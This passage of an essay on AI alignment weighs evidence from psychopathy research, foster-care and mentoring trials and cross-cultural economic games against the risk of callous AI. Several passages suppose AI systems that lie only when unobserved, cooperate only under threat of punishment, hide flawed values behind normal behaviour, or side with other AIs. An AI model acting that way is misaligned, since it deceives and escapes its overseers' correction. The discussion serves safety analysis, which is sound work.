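The evidence on upbringing is mixed. In *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, a study of adult twins, memories of negative parenting correlated at only 0.04 to 0.05 with callousness, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 with other aspects of psychopathy. Adoption studies suggest that parenting matters more. Takahashi and colleagues describe research in which children of antisocial biological parents had a higher risk of callous traits even when another family adopted them at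 or soon after birth, but warm adoptive parents reduced the effect of that inherited risk.

### Weak reactions to other people's distress

Genes could make people callous through many mechanisms. The evidence that they do it by weakening an innate drive comes mainly from measurements of how people react to distress.

People's hearts slow briefly when something disturbing catches their attention. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, people with low callousness scores reacted more strongly to pictures of distress than to neutral pictures, but people with high scores did not. Similarly, in *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain*, published in January 2026, more callous people had a weaker electrical brain response to the sight of someone in pain. The correlation was −0.34, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero.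 Callousness was unrelated to how intense people judged the pain to be, so callous people apparently recognised the pain but reacted to it less.

If the drive Byrnes describes were weak, concern for others would not develop. A child in Tom's place would see that Ana was hurt but feel too little discomfort to form a lasting concern for her.

Other results fit this account less well. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, a study of women in prison, describes earlier brain-scan research as somewhat inconclusive. In one experiment, prisoners with higher PCL-R scores had stronger reactions in the anterior insula, a region associated with empathy for pain, when they saw faces showing pain, fear and sadness. In another, people with psychopathy reacted less than others to videos of hands causing harm or caressing, but the gap shrank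 when the experimenters told them to empathise. The circuits for empathy therefore seem to be present in at least some people with psychopathy, but less easily engaged.

Early experiments also found that people with psychopathic traits react less to their own pain. The underlying difference may therefore be general, such as low arousal, which in Byrnes's account weakens every social reaction. These findings are correlations, so years of indifference to others could also have produced the weak reactions.

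### What this means for a designer

If a weak drive is the main cause, psychopathy mostly reflects differences between people's reward functions, whereas copies of one AI would all share the same reward function. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place for designers to intervene. The human rate of 1.2% would then be a poor guide to the risk for an AI whose drives were set correctly. Some risk would remain, because a fixed reward function would not prevent failures that begin with experience, as they may in anxious, callous children.

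The same evidence is also a reason to worry, because people with psychopathy can reason, plan and charm others while lacking concern for them. An AI with a mistake in its social drives might therefore work well in every other respect, and its designers might not notice the mistake.

A designer's mistake might not have to be large to produce many dangerous minds. Suppose callousness follows a bell curve and the most callous 1.2% of people are dangerous. The threshold for being dangerous is then about 2.26 standard deviations above the average. If a mistake moved the average one standard deviation towards callousness, about 10% of the minds produced would be past the threshold. If it moved the average two standard deviations, about 40% would be. Nobody knows how much an error in code would move the average, but if callousness is a continuum, a process can become much less safe even when no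 drive is completely missing.

Later training might not repair the damage. Tomlinson and colleagues report that standard treatments, such as training for parents, help callous children with conduct problems but do not bring their behaviour into the normal range. Designers could intervene more thoroughly in an AI than therapists can in a child, but they would first have to detect the problem. That could be difficult, because Cleckley's definition of psychopathy includes a convincing appearance of normality.

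Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would be indifferent to others by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from February 2026, he argues that a superintelligent AI of this kind will be ruthless unless designers find a way to prevent it. Such a system searches for whatever actions achieve its objective, so "it's bad to lie" tends to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying". People's evolved social instincts counteract this tendency, and Byrnes says designers do not yet know how to give AI something equivalent. He exempts today's language models because he thinks they get most of their abilities from imitating people. One reader replied that an AI built on imitation might keep human-like goals even after further training made it far more capable. But if Byrnes is right, the low rate of psychopathy in people offers little reassurance about AI, because that rate depends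 on drives that designers would still have to supply.

### Fifty independent minds and fifty copies

Each person develops from their own genes and experiences, so one person's lack of concern for others is usually weak evidence about whether a stranger lacks it too. One copy of a trained AI is better evidence about the other copies, because they all start with the same values.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a process has a 1.2% chance of producing a mind without concern for others. If fifty minds form independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is:

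1 − 0.988^50 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

If a company trains one mind and makes fifty copies, there is a 1.2% chance that all fifty fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is 0.6, the same as if the company trained fifty minds separately. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of prevalence.

| Failure rate | Source of the rate | At least one failure in fifty independent minds | All fifty copies fail |
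|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | Spanish survey | 24% | 0.55% |
| 1.2% | Studies using the PCL-R | 45% | 1.2% |
| 4.5% | All samples combined | 90% | 4.5% |

With independent minds, some failure is quite likely, but the chance that all fifty fail is negligible. It is then reassuring that most people turn out fine, provided the majority can restrain the rest. Human societies rely on this restraint through police, courts and reputations, and hardly anyone is powerful enough to defeat everyone else. In the North American prison samples that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women met the PCL-R threshold, around ten times the rate outside prison. Containment is imperfect, though, as the high rate among employees of companies and other organisations suggests that some callous people do well at work. That rate comes from only 668 people.

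Designers can test one copy of an AI and learn about all of them, which no society can do with its members. But if the test misses a failure, every copy will share it, and there will be no caring majority among them to contain it. If one AI, or one set of copies, dominated the world, people could not contain it either. The outcome would then depend on the one mind the designers had built, even if most minds produced by the same process turn out fine. A 1.2% chance of failure is far too high if the standard is that an AI must never be disastrous.

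Real systems would fall between these extremes. Separate training runs are not independent if they share the same faulty reward function, and copies that keep learning could diverge. The rate of psychopathy in humans is also a poor estimate of the chance of disaster. Most people with psychopathy never cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they lack the power, and people without psychopathy have taken part in atrocities.

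A developer could train several AIs with different reward functions so that they could check one another. That would make total failure less likely, but it would also make it more likely that at least one AI had no concern for anyone. The others would then have to be strong enough to stop it.

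## Changed childhoods: Romanian orphanages and a German mentoring trial

An AI's designers could control its early experience far more tightly than parents control a child's. That control is useful only if early experience affects how a mind treats others. Twin studies, which cover only the childhoods that families happen to provide, seem to suggest that it has little effect. Two groups of researchers instead randomly chose which children's surroundings to change. One group moved infants in Romania from institutions into foster families, and the other gave children from disadvantaged homes in Germany a mentor for a year.

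### Foster care in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001. Researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in six institutions in the city, and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The parents of the remaining 136 had abandoned them at or soon after birth. The researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Institutions like these can keep children fed and sheltered, but each caregiver looks after many children and gives them little individual attention. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child.

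*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines nearly 20 years of results from 130 of the children. It compares the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, although many later moved. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in usual care had gone to live with families, and more than half of the foster children had left their first foster family. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of getting a family early.

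The table shows how far the foster-care group differed from the other group, in standard deviations, averaged over all ages.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking or accepting comfort) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement (approaching strangers without normal caution) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety and low mood | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
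| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| IQ | +0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

The largest effect was on children's ability to bond with a caregiver. Most of the benefits lasted until the final assessment at ages 16 to 18. The effect on aggression and rule-breaking was near zero in early childhood and appeared only in adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a related benefit at age 16. However, caregivers supplied many of the ratings, and foster parents may have rated their children more generously than institution staff did.

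Callousness is the outcome closest to the failure that designers fear most. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of research on children who grew up away from their parents, describes the Bucharest results at age 12. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. This is worrying because extreme cases matter more than the average if an AI must never be disastrous. The estimate is imprecise, though, because a trial of this size can include only a few extreme cases.

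The benefit was stronger in boys and seemed to depend on how caregivers had responded to their distress when the boys were three and a half. Caregivers' warmth did not have the same link with later callousness. This fits the idea that concern for others develops from reactions to distress, but caregivers' responsiveness was not randomized, and some boys may have been easier to comfort.

A study of Romanian children adopted by British families gives some idea of how much deprivation causes lasting harm. Almost no child left the Romanian institutions until the government fell in 1989, so a child's character had little influence on how long they stayed. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, children who spent more than six months in an institution had difficulties that lasted into adulthood, including emotional symptoms and overfamiliarity with strangers. *Early childhood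 deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who spent less than six months there were largely unaffected. Human social development can apparently withstand a short period without normal care.

Deprivation may also damage the ability to learn. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, a study of the Bucharest children at about 12, links deprivation to poorer learning of associations, and links that poorer learning to social problems. If deprivation does cause this damage, experience can change how a mind learns later, as well as what it learns.

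None of this shows whether foster care made the children kinder adults. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports on the Bucharest participants at an average age of 22.6, but it covers their weight, blood pressure and metabolism.

### A year with a mentor

The German trial tested a much smaller change. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven to nine. Each family had a low income, a single parent, or parents without the school qualification for university. The researchers randomly chose 212 children to be offered a mentor through the charity Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), and the other 378 were the control group.

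The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who spent about an afternoon a week with a child. Together they cooked, visited museums or playgrounds, or just talked. On average, a pair met 23 times over nine months, for about 92 hours in total.

The researchers measured prosociality in three ways and gave each equal weight. In three games, children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know. The children also rated three statements about trust, such as "One can trust other people". Their mothers rated how considerate and helpful the children were. The interviewers did not know which children had mentors.

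Soon after the programme ended, the children in the mentoring group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to close the 0.23 gap between disadvantaged and better-off children. Sharing in the games clearly increased and trust probably did, but the mothers' ratings did not change significantly. Two years later the difference was still 0.22, according to an earlier version of the same paper (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2017).

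Only 74% of the children in the mentoring group actually got a mentor, because there were too few volunteers or the pairing fell through. If the offer alone had no effect on the rest, the effect of having a mentor was larger:

0.27 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

The effect is still modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.27 means a random child from the mentoring group would be more prosocial than a random child from the control group about 58% of the time, versus 50% if mentoring did nothing. CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to social programmes, rates the effect after two years as small.

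Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, tested the same children about four years after the programme, when they were around twelve and a half. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it in private and reported whether the prediction was right. A "yes" earned €2.50. Honest children would say yes about one time in six, or 16.7%. In the control group, 64.7% said yes, compared with 53.5% in the mentoring group. Nobody can tell which children lied, but assuming that no child falsely said no, the share of wrong predictions that children reported as right was:

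control group: (64.7 − 16.7) ÷ (100 − 16.7) ≈ 58%

mentoring group: (53.5 − 16.7) ÷ (100 − 16.7) ≈ 44%

The difference of 11 percentage points in "yes" answers has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true effect could be very small or twice as large. Still, the test measures how people behave when they can gain by lying and nobody can catch them, which most questionnaires don't measure. Mentoring seems to have made the children more honest in that situation, but almost half of those who could gain by lying still lied.

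Mentoring also reduced differences between children. It improved honesty most among those with less warm parents, and mentored children lied at almost the same rate regardless of parenting style. It also raised prosociality most among children whose mothers were less prosocial. For an AI designer, this is more encouraging than the average effect, because it suggests that a well-chosen experience can make up for differences in earlier experience.

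Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the mentoring's effect on prosociality to contact with a highly prosocial adult and another 20% to more intense social interaction. These shares come from a statistical analysis of what changed alongside prosociality, so they are less certain than the overall effect. But they fit Byrnes's view that people come to value what those they admire value.

Kosse told BOLD, a website about child development, that the team planned to follow the children to adulthood. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) studied a different programme and found that early support still affected how people made social decisions in middle age.

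### Why twin studies can miss these effects

These trials seem to conflict with the finding that ordinary differences between homes leave little mark on adult personality. The conflict is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose half the homes in a country raised their children's prosociality by 0.27 standard deviations and the other half did not. The variance this created would be:

0.27² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.018

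That is less than 2% of the total, and few twin studies are large enough to detect it. An experience can therefore have a real effect on the children who have it and still explain almost none of the differences between people.

The range of homes matters too. If better homes raise a trait steadily, then:

variance due to homes = (effect of home quality)² × variance in home quality

Suppose differences between homes account for 20% of the variance in a trait across a population. If a study includes only homes that vary half as much in quality, the variance due to homes falls to a quarter of what it was, from 20 units to 5, while the other 80 units stay the same. Homes then account for 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%, of the variance, although a better home still affects any given child as much as before.

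Real studies do restrict the range in this way. Agencies screen adoptive parents, and families in serious trouble are less likely to answer surveys. Hardly any study of ordinary twins includes a home like a Romanian institution. The Bucharest results show that extremely bad experience can do serious harm. Foster care only gave the children something closer to what most children already have, so the results do not show that extremely good experience would make someone unusually good.

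Age is another difference. The German children were about twelve when the researchers tested their honesty, and most still lived with a parent. Byrnes agrees that homes have large effects on children at that stage, but he claims the effects mostly fade after people move out.

### What "non-shared" influences conceal

Kaj Sotala, a writer who coaches people using techniques from psychotherapy, challenged this claim in an online exchange with Byrnes. If a parent encourages one child and criticises another, twin researchers count any resulting difference as an effect of the non-shared environment. Sotala argued that people who say parenting doesn't matter have overlooked this. He cited research on how similarly parents treat siblings, in which parents' reports correlated at about 0.70 between siblings, but children's reports correlated at only 0.25 and outside observers' ratings at 0.20.

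Byrnes replied that good parenting should still show up as a shared influence. A patient parent who responds well to one child will probably respond well to the others, and a drunk, neglectful parent will probably neglect them all. If such parents had lasting effects, adopted siblings should resemble each other as adults in obviously good or bad outcomes, such as happiness or addiction. Adoption studies find hardly any such resemblance.

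They also disagreed about studies in which the identical twin who gets harsher treatment is more callous. Sotala took these as signs that parenting has an effect. Byrnes thought that chance differences in brain development could make one twin more difficult, and that parents then react to this. Sotala agreed that this happens but thought the influence runs both ways, because a person everyone treats as bad may give up trying to be better.

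Sotala then suggested that parents might have large effects that differ unpredictably from child to child. Pushing children to socialise could help a confident child and overwhelm a shy one. Across many families, these effects would cancel out, so growing up together would not make siblings more alike. Byrnes asked what practical difference there was between having no effect and having no predictable effect.

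For a parent, there may be very little, because a parent raises each child once and cannot find out how the same child would have responded to different treatment. An AI designer could train the same system many times, change one experience and see what happens. If the effect of an experience depends on the learner's drives, it varies among children because their drives vary, but it should be more consistent among copies of an AI with one reward function. So if Sotala is right, and the unpredictability does not come mostly from chance, experience could be a much better tool for designers than for parents.

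### Why parents' influence fades

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that if people learn from reward throughout their lives, we should expect parents to have little lasting influence. Children learn what their own drives reward around their parents, then among friends, and later in adult society. As they change jobs, move house and fall in love, they find out what suits them and drop habits that were only worthwhile because a parent was watching.

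Suppose a father praises his daughter every time she tidies her room. She may tidy it for years, but the praise stops once she lives alone. She keeps tidying if she likes an orderly room. Otherwise the habit fades, and after ten years his praise has made little difference.

Byrnes contrasts this with an account in which children learn their values and then get stuck with them. Regional accents and some childhood phobias do persist this way, but he thinks they are exceptions, because adults often change. For example, many Americans who once opposed gay marriage came to accept it, and people can behave very differently with friends than with family.

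The children in the German trial shared more two years after their mentors left and lied less after four years, which is hard to explain if habits disappear as soon as the person who rewarded them leaves. Byrnes's account can accommodate this if the mentors introduced the children to behavior that the children's own drives then continued to reward. For example, a child who had rarely shared anything might have discovered that sharing feels good. The effects of early experience can also last because it steers people towards surroundings that reinforce them. Someone who learns young to love admiration may go into politics, where admiration remains the main reward. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* suggests that foster care may similarly have led to later good experiences that helped its benefits last.

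### Controlling rewards and controlling the reward function

Even during childhood, parents control much less than they seem to. They can offer praise or dessert, but the child's brain determines how rewarding these are, and a rebellious teenager may find praise embarrassing. Parents also can't see what a child is thinking. Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys defiant thoughts and so gets an immediate reward from them, perhaps 3,000 times a day. The parents praise the child only a few times a day, and sometimes reward a child who has misbehaved without getting caught.

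Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, has cited the Soviet Union's failure to create a "New Soviet" person as evidence against the idea that people are whatever their rewards make them. Byrnes agrees that the Soviet state could not do this, but thinks this shows only that authorities do not control people's reward functions. People can still learn all their values from reward if the rule that determines the reward is in their own heads.

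An AI's designer writes its reward function. A parent can only praise a child for comforting a friend, whereas a designer could in principle make another person's distress unpleasant to the AI in itself. The AI would then carry the source of the reward with it. The fading of parental influence is therefore partly encouraging. If learners eventually settle into whatever their own reward function favours, the reward function is a much stronger way to shape them than upbringing. But a badly chosen reward function would also gradually undo a good upbringing, especially in an AI that keeps learning after its release.

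The designer's advantage depends on being able to connect rewards to the right thoughts. Byrnes concedes that designers who cannot read an AI's thoughts are partly in the position of parents. They can reward it for telling the truth when they can check, but an AI that lies whenever they can't check would earn the same reward. A reward function for concern has to detect concern, or at least situations that reliably produce it. Designers are free to write such a function, but it is hard to write.

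### The detached lever

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to relying on upbringing in a 2008 essay called "Detached Lever Fallacy". The name comes from a television story in which a captain removes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid objects and takes it home, and the captain's own ship can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI with loving parents make the same mistake. Love is like the lever in that it works on a child because the child's brain already contains machinery that responds to it.

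He compares this with an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. Although the cold triggers the growth, this animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has fur, because it needs the fur, a way to sense cold and a connection between the two. In the same way, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly and hostile when treated harshly has more complex machinery than a child who turns out the same either way. On this view, evidence that upbringing matters is also evidence of elaborate innate design.

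Both trials fit this description. Foster care in Bucharest worked on infants who were ready to attach to a caregiver, and the German children had some tendency to learn from an adult they liked. The same 92 hours with a student mentor would do nothing for a chess program. They might also do less for a child who reacts weakly to other people's distress, which would help explain why standard treatments don't bring callous children's behaviour into the normal range.

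Byrnes accepts that experience alone is not enough, so he wants to find out how the human social drives work before anyone builds a brain-like AI. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard those drives would be to reproduce. If a modest set of innate circuits and a general learning process are enough, as in Byrnes's sketch of how Tom came to care about Ana, designers might be able to reproduce them. But if children's responses to good care depend on many specialised adaptations, designers could copy the most obvious drives, raise the AI patiently and still find that it had learned only how to please the people raising it.

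## Fairness and cooperation across societies: what varies and what does not

The Romanian and German children all grew up in modern European countries. If the way humans form values reliably makes people prosocial, it should also do so among whale hunters, nomadic herders and families who farm forest clearings, whose childhoods differ far more than those of children from two families in Bonn.

### Dividing money with a stranger

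In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provisionally gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money, say $100. The proposer offers part of it to a second player, the responder, who knows how large the sum is. If the responder accepts an offer of $20, the proposer keeps $80. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer $1, because the responder would accept it over nothing. University students rarely play like this. Their most common offer is half, their average offer is 40 to 45%, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time.

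A proposer may make a generous offer out of fear of rejection rather than kindness. Suppose responders always accept $40 out of $100 but accept $10 only two-thirds of the time. A proposer who offers $40 keeps $60 for certain. One who offers $10 has a two-thirds chance of keeping $90, which also averages $60, so a selfish proposer who disliked risk would offer $40. The dictator game removes this motive because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Students then give 20 to 30% on average, though the most common choice is to give nothing.

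### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early players were students, who live in fairly similar ways wherever they study. Then an experiment with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, found much lower offers. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results after twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once for at least a day's wages, without knowing who their partner was. The table shows some of the results.

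| Society | Average offer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (whale hunters, Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20* |
| Aché (farmers and foragers, Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (herders, East Africa) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (foragers and farmers, Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (forest farmers, Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (forest farmers, Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
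| Quichua (forest farmers, Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

*In Lamalera, responders reacted to offers that the experimenter had made up.

Proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any society. But average offers varied much more than they do among students, and the most common offer ranged from 15% to 50%.

Responders differed too. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were 30% or less. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. The Au and their neighbours, the Gnau, rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. In their villages, accepting a gift creates a debt, which the giver may call in at an inconvenient time, so a very large gift can be unwelcome.

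Researchers also ran the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse the offer, in three of the societies. The Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These amounts were 70%, 86% and 60% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game, and few if any players kept everything. Most of their generosity therefore didn't depend on the other player's power to refuse. But the researchers' presence may partly explain it, because players in these games are usually anonymous to one another but not to the researcher, and many of the researchers had known the communities for a long time.

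People often played the games much as they shared in daily life. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch into set portions for the crew, the sailmaker and many others, and most proposers there split the stake equally. Successful Aché hunters leave their prey outside camp for others to find and give up their own share. The Hadza also share meat widely, but largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. For an AI designer, why people share matters more than how much they offer. A Machiguenga who gives a stranger a quarter of a windfall harms nobody, but an AI that cooperated only out of fear of punishment might stop once nobody could punish it.

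### What predicted the offers

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies in two ways. One ranking reflected how much people's livelihood depended on cooperation outside the close family. The other combined market trade, the size of settlements and political complexity. Together the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variance in average offers between societies. The fitted equation was:

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market score

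The Machiguenga scored 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for markets, so the equation predicts an offer of 34%, but they offered 26%. The Lamalera scored 7 and 9 and offered 57%, compared with a predicted 52%. The equation correctly predicts which group offers more but underestimates the gap. It also rests on few societies and on subjective scores, which the field researchers based on an order they agreed on by standing in a line and swapping places. Nor can it establish that markets make people fairer, since fair-minded people may find it easier to trade.

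Age, sex, education and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals offered. Membership of a society did, but it explained only about 12% of the variance. Even within one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. The researcher paired players at random, so both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The two groups often intermarry, so their innate drives probably differ little, and custom is the likelier explanation.

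Henrich and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "programmable", meaning that people absorb the norms around them and come to value them for their own sake. They cite experiments in which children readily copied adults who behaved generously and also those who behaved selfishly, with effects that lasted for months. This supports the first premise of the argument from human diversity, that similar drives can attach to different things.

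The values people learn may also be quite specific to the situation. In a public goods game, players put money into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. The Orma recognised this as a *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a road or school, in which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma gave more in this game, but not in the ultimatum game. An AI that learned values in this way might behave well in situations that resembled its training and unpredictably in others.

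### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

The games measure how much people give, whereas Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, studied what societies consider good. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that they expected every society to approve of.

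To test this, they searched a large archive of ethnographies, the descriptions anthropologists write of the peoples they live among. They chose 60 societies from all over the world and checked whether each of 3,460 paragraphs presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 presented the behaviour as good.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people consider it good |
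|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping kin | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Reciprocating, including revenge | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 15% |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs indicate that the Chuuk normally approve of respecting property.

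Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and with its violation, then used a computer program to count how often these words appeared in the ethnographies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people get their food. The result is not fully independent of the first, because both studies use the same archive and theory, and Curry worked on both.

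### What the ethnographies leave out

A society counts as valuing fairness only if an ethnographer wrote about it. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more of them. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show whether the other 85% of societies value fairness or reject it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that research of this kind suffers from systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

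The coding was also a problem. Two of the authors coded every paragraph, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis then coded the paragraphs they had marked as relevant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the third coder's agreement with the authors was 0.58 overall but only 0.14 for fairness. The third coder had counted sharing in general, while the authors counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The coders never disagreed about whether a behaviour was good or bad, but the method made negative results unlikely, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and an ethnographer who calls an act brave is usually already praising it.

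Critics also question the choice of behaviours. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral rules about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting others, which the seven behaviours don't obviously cover. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, argues that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may turn out to serve cooperation. For example, rules about corpses may protect others from infection.

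Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, argue that people bend moral rules to suit themselves. They describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Both players valued fairness, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally.

For AI safety, the most serious problem is that people can cooperate in this sense without being kind. The coding instructions give going to war for one's group as an example of helping the group, and revenge as an example of reciprocity. They describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". All 60 societies could approve of everything on the list and still treat outsiders with great cruelty. An AI loyal mainly to other AIs would also fit the pattern.

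Moral codes are also weak evidence about motives. Societies praise honesty partly because some people lie, and an AI could know what every society approves of without caring about any of it.

### Differences within and between countries

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which have about 90% of the world's population. To measure altruism, interviewers asked how willing people were to give to good causes without getting anything back, and how much they would donate from an unexpected €1,000 or its local equivalent. To measure positive reciprocity, they asked how willing people were to return a favour, and how expensive a present they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. The researchers chose these questions because the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real choices.

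Differences between countries accounted for 12.3% of the variance in altruism, 12.0% in positive reciprocity, 8.2% in trust, and 7.0% in negative reciprocity, the willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness. The rest of the variance was within countries.

The formula for the gap between twins makes these shares easier to picture. If 12.3% of the variance is between countries, two people from the same country correlate at 0.123, and the typical gap between them in altruism is:

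√(2 × (1 − 0.123)) ≈ 1.32 standard deviations

The gap between two people from anywhere in the world is 1.41, so sharing a country removes only about 6% of it.

Measurement error makes the contribution of countries look smaller than it is. Random errors mostly cancel out in a national average of about 1,000 people, but not in one person's answers. If 40% of the variance in altruism scores were error, the countries' 12.3% share of the total would be about 20% of the real variance (12.3 ÷ 60). National samples also include hardly anyone from societies as small as the Machiguenga. Still, most of the variation in generosity seems to be among people in the same country. Falk and colleagues also found that altruism and reciprocity were associated with donating, volunteering and helping strangers in almost every country.

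The differences people notice most, such as religion and custom, are between whole societies, but generosity varies mainly among members of the same society. Twin studies suggest that inborn differences account for a good part of that variation. Copies of one AI would not have such differences, which weakens one version of the worry about human diversity.

### Shared drives or shared problems

Together, the studies suggest that societies widely agree that it is good to help kin, return favours and share. They differ over how much people should give, in what form and to whom. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty of revenge sometimes mattered less than the wish for harmony. Views can differ even within one tradition. The philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report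 his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

The reason societies agree partly determines whether a process that leaves so much undetermined could still reliably avoid disaster. If they agree because humans share certain drives, an AI with the same drives should come to approve of much the same things, even if its training environment differed from any human culture.

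But people everywhere also share many problems, such as raising children, settling disputes over food and land, and living with neighbours who can retaliate. In *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, an article on the news site Quartz, Curry explains the common rules as solutions to similar social problems. Selfish but intelligent people might settle on such rules too, because everyone does better under them. An AI that didn't need its neighbours and had nothing to fear from them would have no such reason to cooperate.

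We cannot tell from the ethnographies which explanation is right. Alfano and colleagues note that their theory is about the function of morality, which innate feelings, inherited customs and deliberately designed institutions could all serve.

The theory's account of fairness draws on game theory, where one way to settle a dispute over something divisible is to split it in proportion to each side's bargaining power. Under this rule, two equally powerful sides get half each, a side with nine times the other's power gets 90%, and an AI with overwhelming power would get nearly everything.

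The economist Herbert Gintis thinks weapons made early humans roughly equal, because anyone could kill the strongest man in his sleep. In his view, leaders then had to persuade people instead of dominating them. A very powerful AI might not face this check, so how people treat animals may predict its behaviour better than how they treat one another.

Yet Gintis's account also gives some support to the case for shared drives. He argues that life in these groups favoured people who had internalised norms of fairness. If that happened through natural selection, people still have the resulting drives, and designers could copy them without recreating the circumstances that produced them. If people in each generation instead learn that fairness benefits them, an AI would learn this only in a training environment where fairness benefited it.

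The games offer some evidence for both explanations. People in all three societies that played the dictator game gave money away when the other player could not refuse, which suggests a motive beyond fear of rejection. Drives may explain why people everywhere give something, but offers were higher where daily life rewarded cooperation, which suggests that circumstances affect how generous people become.

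Even in the dictator game, players may have shared out of habit, because they had always lived among people who could help or punish them. On Byrnes's account, such a habit would fade if the learner's own drives did not reward it, and a powerful AI could have years to discover that it no longer needed to share.

AI designers could test whether sharing depends on the threat of retaliation more directly than anthropologists can. They could train several AIs with the same reward function, let other agents retaliate against selfish behaviour in only some of the training runs, and then test every AI where retaliation was impossible. If only the AIs that had faced retaliation shared, and they stopped as they gained experience without it, the agreement among human societies would offer little reassurance about an AI too powerful to retaliate against.

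## Concern for animals: how people treat beings weaker than themselves

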